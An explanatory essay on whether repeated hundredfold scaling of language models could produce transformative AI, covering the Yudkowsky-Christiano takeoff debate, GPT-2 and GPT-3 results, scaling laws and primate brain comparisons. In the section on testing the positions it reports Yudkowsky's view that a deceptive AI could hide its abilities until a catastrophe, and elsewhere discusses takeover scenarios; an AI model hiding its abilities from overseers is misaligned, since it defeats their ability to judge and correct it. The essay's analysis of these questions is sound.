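# Could language models reach transformative AI by growing a hundredfold per generation?

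## What is the argument, and what is the objection to it?

Large language models are computer programs that produce text, and companies have improved them partly by making them larger. In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, which had about a hundred times as many adjustable numbers as GPT-2, its 2019 predecessor. The argument is that if developers kept taking steps of that size every few years, most steps might bring modest improvements, but one might produce a system that changes the world. The main objection is that making models larger is the wrong approach, because somebody first has to discover how to make a machine intelligent.

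### Size, text and computation

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called *parameters*. A model's size is its number of parameters. A *hundredfold step* makes a model about a hundred times larger from one generation to the next.

The model takes in text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. In *pretraining*, the first and usually the largest stage of training, it receives long stretches of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training software then adjusts all the parameters slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next token more likely. The *loss* measures how badly the model predicts tokens, so lower is better, but it does not measure whether the model can write a working program. It is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token.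 A probability of one quarter gives a loss of about 1.39, and a probability of one half gives 0.69.

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Engineers commonly estimate it as 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. Training a model with a hundred times as many parameters on the same amount of text therefore takes a hundred times the compute, or ten thousand times if the amount of text also grows a hundredfold. "Scaling" often means increasing parameters, text and compute together.

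*Transformative AI* is AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. By this definition, a highly capable system that nobody allowed to act would not qualify.

### Where the argument comes from

The argument grew out of a dispute about how fast AI would change the world. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) traces the dispute to a 2008 debate between the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Hanson expected the change to take decades or longer, as industrialisation did. Yudkowsky expected the decisive part to take between a few hours and a few years.

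Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, argued for a gradual takeoff in a 2018 essay titled "Takeoff Speeds". He made a testable prediction that world output will double over a complete four-year interval before it doubles in a single year. World output now doubles in roughly 25 years, by Alexander's figure, which means growth of just under 3% a year. Doubling in four years takes about 19% a year, and doubling in one year takes 100%. Christiano's "slow takeoff" would therefore still be very fast, and is slow only compared with one in which growth goes from ordinary to explosive with little in between. His general position is *gradualism*, the view that AI with very large effects will come after AI with somewhat smaller but still large effects. Alexander reports that Christiano gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

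Christiano reasoned that a worse version of a thing is easier to build than the thing itself, so if many people are trying, somebody will build the worse version first. A slightly worse version of an enormously powerful AI would still have enormous effects. Yudkowsky responded to Christiano's essay in September 2021 and then argued with him in a chat room. He accepted that precursors usually exist but denied that they must matter much. He wrote that an earlier system may contain nineteen of the twenty insights a later one needs without having 95% of its ability. He pointed out that no cryptocurrency had appeared a year before Bitcoin with nearly all of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

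Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, summarized all this for a wider audience on 4 April 2022, covering the hundredfold argument in two sentences. He notes that parameter counts grew a hundredfold from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and supposes that developers might repeat this every few years, mostly with incremental results, until "one time it will conquer the world". The wording is Alexander's paraphrase, not a quotation from either man.

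In his next sentence he withdraws the concession, writing on Yudkowsky's behalf that even talking about multiplying parameters is "giving Paul too much credit". The credit goes to Christiano because the *input* in the story is gradual, even though a step that conquers the world is not. Developers increase the number of parameters by a known amount on a rough schedule, which fits Christiano's picture of technology as an industry that grows steadily. Yudkowsky thinks that decisive inventions, such as the first aeroplane and the first atomic bomb, came from a *key insight*, a discovery that makes a thing work at all rather than making a working thing larger. The debate's term for this is "secret sauce".

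### What the argument needs, and what the objection denies

The argument works only if developers can keep multiplying model size. Two generations of hundredfold growth would make models ten thousand times larger, and three would make them a million times larger. If each generation takes three years, size has to grow about 4.6-fold every year, and if each takes two years, tenfold. The supply of money, chips and electricity has to keep pace with that growth.

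The argument also requires that equal multiplications of size can bring unequal gains. Alexander imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Going from 5 to 15 results in a minor paper about a benchmark, while going from 66 to 200 changes society completely. The example shows that smooth growth in an input is compatible with an abrupt effect, but it is no evidence that AI behaves this way, since nobody has such a scale to measure with.

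One of the steps must then cross a *threshold*, a point where a modest increase in input produces a far larger change in what a system can do or in its effect on the world. Alexander supports this with Yudkowsky's comparison of chimpanzee and human brains.

Finally, that step must be within reach. A threshold ten hundredfold steps away would be of no practical interest. Alexander hedges with "maybe" and doesn't estimate which step it would be. One or two disappointing generations of models therefore can't refute the argument, because the threshold could still be further out. A hard limit on growth would count against it, and so would good reason to think that models will lack something essential however large they get.

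Yudkowsky accepts that there are thresholds, but denies that a language model's size is what carries AI across one. In the 2021 exchanges he described GPT-3's training procedure as mass memorisation of shallow, overlapping patterns, which covers many subjects without generalising far beyond its data. He doubted that anyone could turn GPT-3 into an explosively self-improving system by spending a quadrillion dollars to enlarge it. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had discussed sums that large, but replied that she had not meant them for enlarging GPT-3 and that such a system would probably need a different architecture. So few of the people whose debate gave rise to the hundredfold argument defended it in its pure form.

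Scale still matters in Yudkowsky's view. He imagined somebody putting together the parts of a general intelligence: perception, a library of concepts, several kinds of memory, and reflection on top. Once one such brain works, he wrote, its makers can build one a hundred times as large by using a hundred times as many GPUs, the chips that run neural networks. The hundredfold step therefore multiplies the result of an earlier breakthrough, rather than causing the breakthrough as it does in Alexander's story.

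Much then depends on how much extra computation it takes to make up for a missing insight. Yudkowsky tentatively offered the transformer, the 2017 network design used in the GPT models, as an example of secret sauce. Christiano guessed that the older design it replaced, given continued small fixes, would lag only about threefold behind in language modelling. If he is right, a developer without the insight could make up for it with a few times more computation, and the distinction between size and insight matters much less. If the older design instead levels off at large sizes, no amount of computation would make up for the missing insight. Yudkowsky rightly asked how the two designs compared at high enough scales, and Christiano's guess does not settle that question.

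### Two disputes and four positions

Whether size or a key insight brings transformative AI is a separate question from how suddenly it arrives, though people often treat the objection as a claim that it will arrive suddenly. A larger model could cross a threshold abruptly, while a new idea could work poorly at first and take years to matter.

Christiano told Yudkowsky that models "get better continuously as you scale them up", and he called deep learning (the use of many-layered neural networks) a stereotypical industry that was scaling up in an increasingly predictable way. He counts improvements in method, not only greater scale, as part of that steady progress. In a later discussion, he put the revenue of large general models at around $1 billion for 2023 and said he had gone from a 25% to a 50% chance that scaling up deep learning leads to transformation soon.

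The essayist Gwern Branwen comes closest to arguing that scale can bring sudden change. He has long defended the scaling hypothesis, which holds that intelligence comes from applying simple neural units and learning algorithms to varied experience at a large enough scale. Matthew Barnett had observed that the GPT models mostly continued an existing trend on a standard test of text prediction. In a comment that Alexander reprints, Gwern replied that nobody could tell from this trend what the models would be able to do. He wrote that even OpenAI's staff could not have said in 2015 that interesting behaviour would begin at around a billion parameters and become really impressive at around a hundred billion. Those two figures are a hundredfold apart. But Gwern was writing about abilities, not about conquering the world, and he also thinks that progress stops unless new paradigms keep appearing.

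Yudkowsky and the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes both expect a key insight and a sudden advance in AI. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) describes a small team building a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent in days, weeks or perhaps months, using very little compute. He credits this scenario especially to Yudkowsky. Byrnes says he disagrees with researchers who focus on language models because they expect such models to scale to superintelligence and he does not.

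Fewer people argue that transformative AI needs a key insight but would still arrive gradually, though the position is coherent. By Alexander's account, Hanson is close to this view. Hanson expected many inventors to build on one another's work with no single decisive moment, and he thought the first AIs would be human brains copied into computers, which is very different from enlarging a language model. Christiano also has a version of this view as a fallback. He told Yudkowsky that innovations start small and become more like industries as they grow, so even a real breakthrough would probably be weak at first.

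### What each position predicts

| Position | What to expect | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Scale, gradual (Christiano) | Usefulness rises fairly smoothly with size and compute; AI revenue reaches tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth explodes; a four-year doubling of world output precedes a one-year doubling | A huge jump in a field where companies already spend heavily; explosive growth with no four-year doubling before it |
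| Scale, sudden (Gwern, roughly) | Loss falls smoothly while important abilities appear at sizes that nobody named in advance | Abilities that forecasters can read off from smaller models; larger models that bring little beyond a lower loss |
| Key insight, sudden (Yudkowsky, Byrnes) | Language models improve but go on lacking something essential; a new design then overtakes everything quickly | Enlarged language models that acquire the missing abilities or transform the economy |
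| Key insight, gradual (Hanson, roughly) | Transformation waits for new methods, whose first versions are weak and improve over years | Enlargement that suffices without new methods; a first version that is already decisive |

Some of these tests are weaker than they look. Yudkowsky does not accept world output as a measure of AI progress, because regulators can keep useful machines off the market and a deceptive AI could hide its abilities. He expects output to grow at an ordinary rate until the catastrophe. Alexander complains that, until the catastrophe happens, no one can distinguish this scenario from one in which progress simply stays steady.

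Christiano tried to find evidence in revenue instead. Suppose that believers in a fast takeoff are unsure how much general AI will earn per year before takeoff, and spread their probability evenly over the six factors of ten between $10 million and $10 trillion. Revenue of $1 billion is two factors of ten up that range, so they would have given only a two-thirds chance of reaching it, while believers in a slow takeoff would have thought it nearly certain. Reaching $1 billion should therefore multiply the odds in favor of a slow takeoff by 3/2. Reaching $100 billion, four factors of ten up, should multiply the original odds by 3.

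Byrnes answered that his view predicts nothing about the revenue of language models, any more than the conservation of energy predicts the half-life of tritium. Christiano replied that anyone who forecasts a fast takeoff also forecasts that weaker systems will not transform the world first. Christiano seems right about that, but it leaves open how much revenue would count as evidence against Byrnes. Byrnes allowed that language models might matter as much as the internet without becoming transformative, so $100 billion a year is poor evidence against him, though tens of trillions would be much stronger evidence.

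Better scores do not settle the question either. A June 2026 update to the essay *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* points out that Stockfish 18 crushes Stockfish 17, which crushes Stockfish 16, yet chess engines are not going to take over the world. On this view, language models may keep improving at some things while remaining bad at others that matter more. Testing the view requires a list of those other things. Byrnes has named some that researchers can look for: inventing useful concepts that no human has had, noticing and repairing contradictions among one's own beliefs, and retaining the results permanently. He thought language models could do a little of this, but not well enough to repeat it indefinitely without going wrong.

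Even if the objection is correct, it need not mean a long wait. Alexander (2026), in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, applies Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something should last about as long again as it already has. Nine years have passed since the transformer, so the median estimate for another advance of that importance is nine more years, with a 25% chance of one within three. For an advance as large as deep learning, he gets sixteen years, with a 25% chance within five. The arithmetic is sound, since the usual form of the rule puts the 25% mark at one third of the time already elapsed. But each estimate is based on a single interval and doesn't account for how many people are now searching.

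Yudkowsky said in 2021 that it would favour his side if GPT-style systems stopped improving and needed a new architecture to get much further. This would make it more likely that humans differ from their ape ancestors in kind as well as in size. Christiano thought this test would be too easy to meet if *any* design change counted, since OpenAI had already changed the normalisation, the rescaling of numbers between a network's layers, between GPT-2 and GPT-3. Yudkowsky would not call that an architectural innovation. He said the transformer was one, but declined to explain where he drew the line because he did not want to give anyone ideas.

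## What changed between GPT-2 and GPT-3?

GPT-3 had about 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2. OpenAI also trained it on more text and with far more computation, but left the design of the network almost unchanged, so this step is close to a direct test of the hundredfold argument. GPT-2 was only 13 times as large as GPT-1, so this was the only hundredfold step among the first three GPT models.

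### The three models

| | GPT-1 (2018) | GPT-2 (2019) | GPT-3 (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 117 million | 1.5 billion | 175 billion |
| Growth over the previous model | – | about 13 times | about 117 times |
| Training text | about 7,000 books, used 100 times over | about 40 GB of web pages; token count unpublished | 300 billion tokens |
| Context length (tokens the model can take in at once) | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
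| Training compute (petaflop/s-days) | about 1 | unpublished | about 3,640 |

A petaflop/s-day is the number of operations a machine performs in a day at 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, or 8.64 × 10<sup>19</sup>. The GPT-3 figure comes from the usual estimate of 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of parameters (175 billion) and *D* is the number of training tokens (300 billion). This gives 3.15 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations.

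OpenAI never said how long it trained GPT-2, so the growth in compute from GPT-2 to GPT-3 has to be estimated. In the same period, its researchers normally trained their experimental models, some as large as GPT-2, on about 131 billion tokens. If GPT-2 was trained on a similar number, compute grew about 270-fold, more than twice the growth in parameters.

The design hardly changed. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reports one difference from GPT-2's architecture, which is that in alternating layers each token draws on a limited stretch of nearby text instead of everything before it. GPT-3 kept GPT-2's normalisation, so Christiano seems to be mistaken in citing it as a design change between the two models. The training data changed more. OpenAI had filtered GPT-2's data to keep only English, whereas about 7% of the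 words in GPT-3's data were in other languages.

Between GPT-2 and GPT-3, other groups built models with 8, 11 and 17 billion parameters. GPT-3 was therefore about ten times as large as the largest earlier model of its kind (one that uses all its parameters on every token). Brown and colleagues note that each of the smaller increases had brought improvements too. "A hundredfold per generation" describes one company's releases over 15 months rather than an established pace across the field.

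### What the scaling law predicted

OpenAI had a quantitative reason to expect the larger model to be better. Four months before GPT-3 appeared, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, reported how loss fell as they trained models of between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. The results fitted a power law, in which multiplying the input by a given factor always multiplies the output by the same factor:

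*L* = (8.8 × 10<sup>13</sup> / *N*)<sup>0.076</sup>

Here *L* is the loss, and *N* is the number of parameters, excluding those that only convert tokens into numbers for the network. Doubling *N* multiplies the loss by 2<sup>−0.076</sup>, or 0.95. Increasing *N* a hundredfold multiplies the loss by 100<sup>−0.076</sup>, or about 0.70.

The formula gives a loss of 2.30 for a model of GPT-2's size and 1.60 for one of GPT-3's size. Those losses correspond to typical probabilities (geometric means) of 10% and 20% for the correct next token, so a step of more than a hundredfold should roughly double that probability. Another hundredfold step would bring the loss down to 1.13 and the typical probability up to 32%. Both steps reduce the loss by about the same proportion, but the absolute reduction shrinks from 0.70 to 0.47.

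The law holds only when the developer has enough text and trains for long enough that size is the only bottleneck. If size grows while the amount of text stays fixed, or the reverse, returns diminish. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that a model eight times as large needs about five times as much text to avoid a penalty. By the same rule, a model a hundred times as large needs about thirty times as much. The law's constants also depend on the text and on how it is divided into tokens. Kaplan and colleagues had no theory of why the law held, and *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still describes the reason as unclear. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 work on deep learning theory, treats such laws as local empirical models because different experiments give different slopes.

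GPT-3 was a severe test of the scaling law, which had been based on small models and never checked at anything near that scale. The law held when Brown and colleagues extended the trend in compute by another factor of 100, with at most a slight departure.

But Kaplan and colleagues also calculated where their own laws must fail. They had found that the most efficient way to use extra compute was mostly to enlarge the model, while increasing the training text slowly. If a developer keeps doing this, the loss predicted from compute eventually falls below the lowest loss that so little text would allow. The two predictions start to conflict at around a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten. A model a hundred times the size of GPT-3 would have 17.5 trillion, above the upper end of that range. The law therefore supported the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3, but not a second step of the same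 size. More text might move the limit, and these figures date from 2020, before researchers at DeepMind revised the balance between size and text in 2022.

### What the larger models could do

A lower loss matters only if it brings useful abilities. To find out whether it does, Brown and colleagues trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each on 300 billion tokens from the same mixture of text. Because the text was held constant, comparing these models shows the effect of size more clearly than comparing GPT-2 with GPT-3. The model with 1.3 billion parameters was close to GPT-2's size, and the largest had 135 times as many parameters.

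OpenAI tested the GPT-3 models mainly by *few-shot* prompting. The tester writes a prompt with solved examples of a task, usually 10 to 100, followed by an unsolved one, and the model continues the text. The model's parameters stay the same throughout. The ability to do tasks this way attracted the most attention, because earlier systems normally needed *fine-tuning*, extra training on thousands of labelled examples for each new task.

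| Few-shot task | 125 million | 1.3 billion | 13 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition (% correct) | 2.0 | 4.5 | 55.5 | 100 |
| Two-digit multiplication (% correct) | 1.35 | 2.85 | 7.05 | 29.2 |
| English to German translation (BLEU) | 3.4 | 17.1 | 26.6 | 29.7 |
| SAT analogies (% correct; guessing gives 20) | 30.5 | 40.6 | 53.5 | 65.2 |
| Adversarial inference, round 1 (% correct; guessing gives 33) | 32.1 | 32.5 | 33.3 | 36.8 |
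| Reversing the letters of a word (% correct) | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

Addition improved the most. The model nearest GPT-2 in size could barely add two-digit numbers, while the largest made no mistakes on 2,000 such problems. GPT-3 did worse on longer sums, scoring 80% on three-digit addition, about 25% with four digits and under 10% with five. Memorisation is an unlikely explanation. When Brown and colleagues searched the training text for their 2,000 three-digit additions, they found only 17, and the model's errors included failing to carry a one, which suggests it was attempting the calculation.

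Gains in English-to-German translation shrank as the models grew. On BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one, the first tenfold increase in size added 13.7 points, the next added 9.5, and the last, which was more than thirteenfold, added only 3.1. The best specialised system scored 41.2. The models did better translating into English, which is unsurprising given that 93% of their training text was English.

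On some tasks, increasing the model's size barely helped. None of the eight models could reverse the letters of a word, probably because a token usually covers most of a word, so the model doesn't receive the individual letters. Dividing up the text differently might help more with this task than another hundredfold increase in size. On adversarial inference, in which the model must judge whether one sentence follows from another, only the largest model did better than guessing, and only slightly. GPT-3 also scored 49.4%, no better than chance, when asked whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even though the researchers tried several phrasings of the question.

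*The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) reproduced a chart in which mean accuracy over 42 benchmarks rose steadily with model size, and fastest in the few-shot setting. The average hides how much results varied between benchmarks, and Brown and colleagues, who made the chart, had cautioned against treating it as a rigorous measure.

GPT-3's articles were also harder to distinguish from human writing. In a test with about 80 participants per model, readers could tell short machine-written news articles from human ones 62% of the time for the 1.3-billion-parameter model and 52% of the time, barely above chance, for GPT-3.

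### How people read the result

On LAMBADA, a test in which a model must supply the last word of a passage, GPT-3 scored 76% without examples and 86% with them, against a previous best of 68%. Before GPT-3, it was reasonable to think that the gains from making models larger were shrinking. Critics had pointed out that doubling model size had recently raised LAMBADA scores by only 1.5 percentage points, and had concluded that growing models by more orders of magnitude was not the way forward. Gwern had also suspected that the gains were slowing and that growth beyond 100 billion parameters might be hard to justify.

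GPT-3 changed Gwern's mind about that. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, written in 2020, he argued that the model had still improved on schedule despite its old design and crude training on a narrow range of web text. He thought a model with trillions of parameters was affordable, at perhaps $10 million to $100 million, and proposed scaling up by another 100 to 1,000 times. He also distinguished a strong version of the hypothesis, in which developers already have a design worth enlarging, from a weak one, which he attributed to DeepMind. In the weak version, researchers must still find the right algorithms piece by piece, and can then enlarge each piece. This is close to Yudkowsky's picture of a brain that somebody first assembles and then enlarges.

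Gwern argues that better prediction of text should lead to intelligence because a model learns easy patterns first, such as spelling and common phrases, and can then reduce its loss further only by mastering harder ones. For example, in a sentence about Janelle, who ate ice cream because "she" likes sweet things, a model that always gets the pronoun right gains less than 0.02 bits per character over one that guesses, even though every reader would notice the error. By this reasoning, the last small reductions in loss require the most understanding. Gwern admitted that the argument had never quite convinced him, because the text or model size needed might have been impossibly large, but GPT-3 persuaded him that they were not.

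His claim that GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73, needs correcting, because the 3.3 is in bits and the 1.73 is almost certainly in nats, the natural-logarithm units used above. GPT-2's loss was about 2.30 nats, so the reduction was about 25%, and even that compares losses on different collections of text. This makes GPT-3's gains look more impressive, since they came with a smaller improvement in prediction. He also asked what a further 30% reduction, to 1.24, would bring. That reduction would have been slightly larger in proportion than the last, but he assumed a thousand times more compute to reach it.

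"Developmental Stages of GPTs", a 2020 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, went furthest. It compared GPT-3 with GPT-2 and concluded that GPT-N might be transformative for some moderate N, with no further conceptual breakthrough. Alexander summarised almost the same argument two years later. The argument rests on a comparison of two models and on the assumption that more scale would supply whatever GPT-3 still lacked.

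Another blogger, nost, reached the opposite verdict in a post titled "GPT-3: a disappointing paper". *larger language models may disappoint you* (nost, 2021) later explained that the complaint was about the evidence and not necessarily the model. It compared the evidence to finding a superintelligent alien and reporting only the IQ score it got while drunk and playing eight games of chess.

In the later post, nost accepted that loss would keep falling with scale, that it might fall all the way to the true randomness of text, and that a perfect predictor of text would have most human abilities. The dispute was over how quickly scaling would make models more intelligent. If a noticeable gain in intelligence takes one tenfold increase in scale, the next few models matter a great deal, but if it takes a hundred such increases, they hardly matter. The only evidence for the faster rate was that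 GPT-3 was cleverer than GPT-2, and nost doubted that few-shot tests had shown this, because a larger model may be better at the task or only better at working out from the prompt which task is intended.

The main evidence was a comparison with BERT-Large, a 2018 Google model about one five-hundredth of GPT-3's size. After fine-tuning, BERT-Large did about as well as GPT-3 on most of the tasks both had attempted. On SuperGLUE, a collection of language tests, BERT-Large averaged 69.0 and GPT-3 averaged 71.8. Either GPT-3 had abilities that prompting failed to bring out, or a 500-fold increase in size had added very little.

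This objection is good for some of the results but weak for others. BERT-Large had been fine-tuned on about 125,000 examples, while GPT-3 saw 32 per task, so the two scores measure different things. Misunderstanding the task is a poor explanation for the arithmetic results, because a prompt full of solved additions leaves little doubt about the task, and the 1.3-billion-parameter model still got more than 95% of the answers wrong. The objection is stronger for the word-meaning test, where BERT-Large scored 69.6% to GPT-3's 49.4% and nost thought the prompts were poor. By November 2021 nost no longer stood by every claim in the draft, and had added that a newer method of tuning prompts made GPT models competitive with BERT models of similar size. That method removes one of GPT's disadvantages but doesn't show how much the extra size helped.

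In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, from May 2022, Gwern, a leading advocate of scaling, recalled that researchers had first dismissed GPT-3 as a waste of computation, then claimed within half a year to have expected it, and finally complained that better results from larger models were boringly obvious. He maintained that the scaling curves had not bent. But he also predicted that parameter counts would stop growing for models that use all their parameters on every token, with Google's PaLM as the peak, because developers would do better to train models of that size on more text. Only weeks earlier, Alexander had imagined parameter counts continuing to grow a hundredfold per generation.

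### What one step can establish

The step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 showed that transformers keep improving between one billion and a hundred billion parameters, which some had doubted. It also showed that enlarging a model can produce useful abilities without a new design. For example, GPT-3 could add two-digit numbers without a special arithmetic module.

OpenAI's comparison of eight models cannot show that the extra parameters themselves caused the gain. All eight trained on the same number of tokens, so the larger ones also used proportionately more compute. OpenAI did not train the 1.3-billion-parameter model on a hundred times more text in this experiment, so the results don't establish how much of the gain a smaller model could have made with longer training.

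The results are also a poor guide to the size of the next gain. Extrapolating from the translation scores would have suggested that the next step would bring little, while extrapolating from multiplication would have suggested a large gain. Even a correct forecast of the loss would not determine how much abilities would improve. Kaplan and colleagues compared loss to the size of an economy, which can grow smoothly without indicating which technologies are behind the growth. Researchers also disagree about whether abilities really appear suddenly or only seem to because of how they are scored.

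The claim that a hundredfold step will eventually transform the world can be checked against only one such step up to GPT-3, and that step did not transform it. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a probability from very few trials, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. It would give the next step a one-in-three chance of being transformative, but two of the three cases behind that estimate are imaginary.

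## Does the step from chimpanzee to human brains support a threshold?

The hundredfold step to GPT-3 did not transform the world, so anyone who expects a later step to do so needs other evidence. Yudkowsky's main example is the human brain. According to Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the steps from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee and from chimpanzee to human each multiplied the number of neurons by roughly four. The first produced a cleverer animal, but the second led to mathematics, nuclear bombs and spaceships. If equal multiplications of brain size had such unequal results, equal multiplications of model size might too.

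The argument uses rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, our living relatives, as stand-ins for our extinct ancestors. It also assumes that brain size explains the difference, rather than something else that changed at the same time, and that AI development resembles evolution in the ways that matter.

### How many neurons?

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel called the human brain "a linearly scaled-up primate brain" in *The Human Brain in Numbers* (2009). Her laboratory counts neurons by dissolving brain tissue until only the cell nuclei remain, mixing them evenly through a liquid, and counting the nuclei in small samples. A stain shows which nuclei belong to neurons.

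| | Whole brain (neurons) | Cerebral cortex (neurons) | Basis of the whole-brain figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhesus monkey | 6.4 billion | 1.7 billion | Count |
| Chimpanzee | about 28 billion | about 6 to 7 billion | Inference from brain size |
| Human | 86 billion | 16 billion | Count, four brains |
| African elephant | 257 billion | 5.6 billion | Count, one animal |

The first step therefore multiplied the number of neurons by about 4.4 and the second by about 3.1. In the cerebral cortex, the folded outer part of the brain that handles most perception, planning and language, the increases were roughly 3.8-fold and 2.5-fold. If anything, the correction supports Yudkowsky's argument, because the second step brought the larger change with a smaller increase in neurons.

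The human figure of 86 billion neurons replaced a widely quoted 100 billion. In BrainFacts' *How Many Neurons Are in the Brain?*, Herculano-Houzel describes it as the average so far and says the brain has about as many cells that are not neurons. According to Live Science's *Human Brain Loses Billions of Neurons in New Analysis*, the four brains studied came from men aged 50 to 71. The sample is small, but an error of eight billion either way would still leave humans with 2.8 to 3.4 times as many neurons as chimpanzees.

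The chimpanzee total of 28 billion neurons is less certain, because Herculano-Houzel inferred it from a general rule that primate brain mass grows roughly as the number of neurons to the power 1.1. A human brain weighs about 1,500 grams and a chimpanzee's about 400, so by this rule humans have about 3.3 times as many neurons ((1,500/400)<sup>1/1.1</sup>), close to the 3.1 above. Since she assumed that chimpanzees follow the rule, the total can't be evidence that they do.

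The step to the human brain looks even smaller from other apes. Editage's *Total number of cortical neurons distinguishes the human brain* gives gorillas and orangutans nine billion cortical neurons each, so humans have only 1.8 times as many. Gorillas do not seem cleverer than chimpanzees, so a difference of two or three billion cortical neurons does not by itself determine what an animal can do.

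### Elephants and synapses

Elephants have three times as many neurons as humans but only about a third as many in the cortex, although their cortex weighs twice as much. This makes them a less serious problem for arguments from neuron counts than their total suggests. Herculano-Houzel writes in Nautilus' *The Paradox of the Elephant Brain* that her group counted about 251 billion neurons in an African elephant's cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to control movement. That is 98% of the elephant's neurons, whereas most mammals have 80% or less there. The AI researcher Carl Shulman, who joined the 2021 debate, suggested that elephants need so many to control the trunk.

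Counting only cortical neurons removes the elephant as a counterexample, but the long-finned pilot whale remains one. Using a different method, Mortensen and colleagues estimated in 2014 that its neocortex has about 37 billion neurons, more than twice the human figure in the table. So having the most neurons, even in the cortex, does not guarantee that a species will develop science and technology.

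Parameters should also be compared with *synapses*, the junctions through which one neuron influences another, rather than with neurons. Most of a network's parameters set the strength of connections between its units, and training changes those strengths, much as learning strengthens or weakens synapses. Neurons correspond more closely to the units, and the number of units can be a poor guide to the number of parameters. If every unit in a layer of 1,000 connects to every unit in the next layer of 1,000, the two layers share a million connections. Doubling the size of both layers gives four million.

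This distinction matters for the elephant. Nearly all cerebellar neurons are tiny granule cells, which receive only about four inputs each, while a large cortical neuron receives thousands. In humans too, about 69 billion of the 86 billion neurons are in the cerebellum. Comparing chimpanzee and human synapses would therefore be more useful, but good totals for whole brains are hard to find. If humans have more synapses per neuron than chimpanzees, the last step was larger than threefold in synapses.

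Even so, the step from chimpanzee to human brains was probably much smaller than the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3. Multiplying by 3.1 four times gives about 92, so a hundredfold step is roughly four chimpanzee-to-human steps. Nobody knows whether a synapse is equivalent to a parameter, but the comparison does show that a large multiplication is not enough. The starting point also matters, and developers can't tell from the brain figures how close their models are to a comparable point.

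### Evolution was not trying to build engineers

Christiano admitted that the example was awkward for his view. He argued that natural selection had favoured chimpanzees for surviving and reproducing, which takes somewhat different abilities from making technology, doing science or accumulating culture. A simple change might therefore have made them much better at technology without helping them much to survive or reproduce. Traits that evolution is not selecting for can change abruptly in this way, even if the traits it selects for improve gradually.

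Developers, by contrast, try to make AI useful. If a simple change would make a product ten times better, some company should find it early, while its systems are still weak in other ways. Alexander compares evolution to a company that designs brilliant products for years without a sales department. Sales rise sharply when it finally opens one, but only because it had ignored an obvious opportunity. AI companies are unlikely to overlook such an obvious way to make their products more useful.

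Christiano added that the prior probability of his explanation limits how much anyone should learn from the human case. Suppose someone gives his explanation a probability *p* before considering the apes. If the explanation is right, a sudden jump in usefulness is likely even though intelligence improves smoothly. The jump therefore has a probability of about *p* or more if intelligence is smooth, and of at most 1 if it has a threshold, so observing the jump can multiply the odds in favour of a threshold by at most about 1/*p*. The odds can at most double if *p* is one half, but could rise tenfold if *p* is one tenth. Yudkowsky replied that accounts that explain away the few awkward data points often deserve a low prior, so the two men in effect disagreed about *p*.

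Yudkowsky's more substantial reply was that natural selection had not favoured early humans for building nuclear plants either. It had favoured them for chipping handaxes, making water pouches and outwitting one another, yet the same brains could learn nuclear physics, chemistry and metallurgy. Evolution works by adding genes, and it had time to add relatively few, so he argued that some fairly small addition to a chimpanzee-like design must bring a great many abilities at once. Such designs exist whether or not evolution was selecting for them, and AI developers might come across one.

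He granted that the rise of general ability should look somewhat different when people are aiming for it. He also thought it very plausible that AI would first become general while it was less sophisticated than a chimpanzee's brain. But he denied that this guarantees years of moderately powerful AI, because somebody could give the new system a hundred times more computation and reach something dangerous soon after.

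Christiano's reply explains why chimpanzees never developed some abilities that were within their reach. It works less well as a prediction about AI, because the managers in Alexander's example know what a sales department is. An AI company may badly want a system that can do original science without knowing which change would produce one. Competition closes a gap quickly when people can see how to close it. The chimpanzee case does not settle whether AI companies can see how, which is again the dispute about the key insight.

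The case is also weak evidence about timing. Alexander notes that about seven million of the roughly 500 million years of animal evolution separate humans from their last common ancestor with chimpanzees. He dates the start of AI history to the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, 66 years before his essay. The same fraction of those 66 years gives about one year between chimpanzee-level and human-level AI. By Christiano's test, that would be a fast takeoff, since a chimpanzee-level AI probably couldn't double world output. Alexander calls the comparison very unlikely and forced, and there is no obvious reason why AI research should keep evolution's proportions.

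The change over those seven million years was quick on an evolutionary timescale, but there were intermediate stages. *Homo erectus*, Alexander writes, probably had language but no mathematics, and spread across most of the Old World without dominating it as modern humans do.

### Culture as the sharp change

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who debated Yudkowsky in the same series of conversations, once found the human example fairly convincing but changed his mind after looking at the details. He thinks part of the human leap came from a sharp change in culture, which AI would not go through in the same way.

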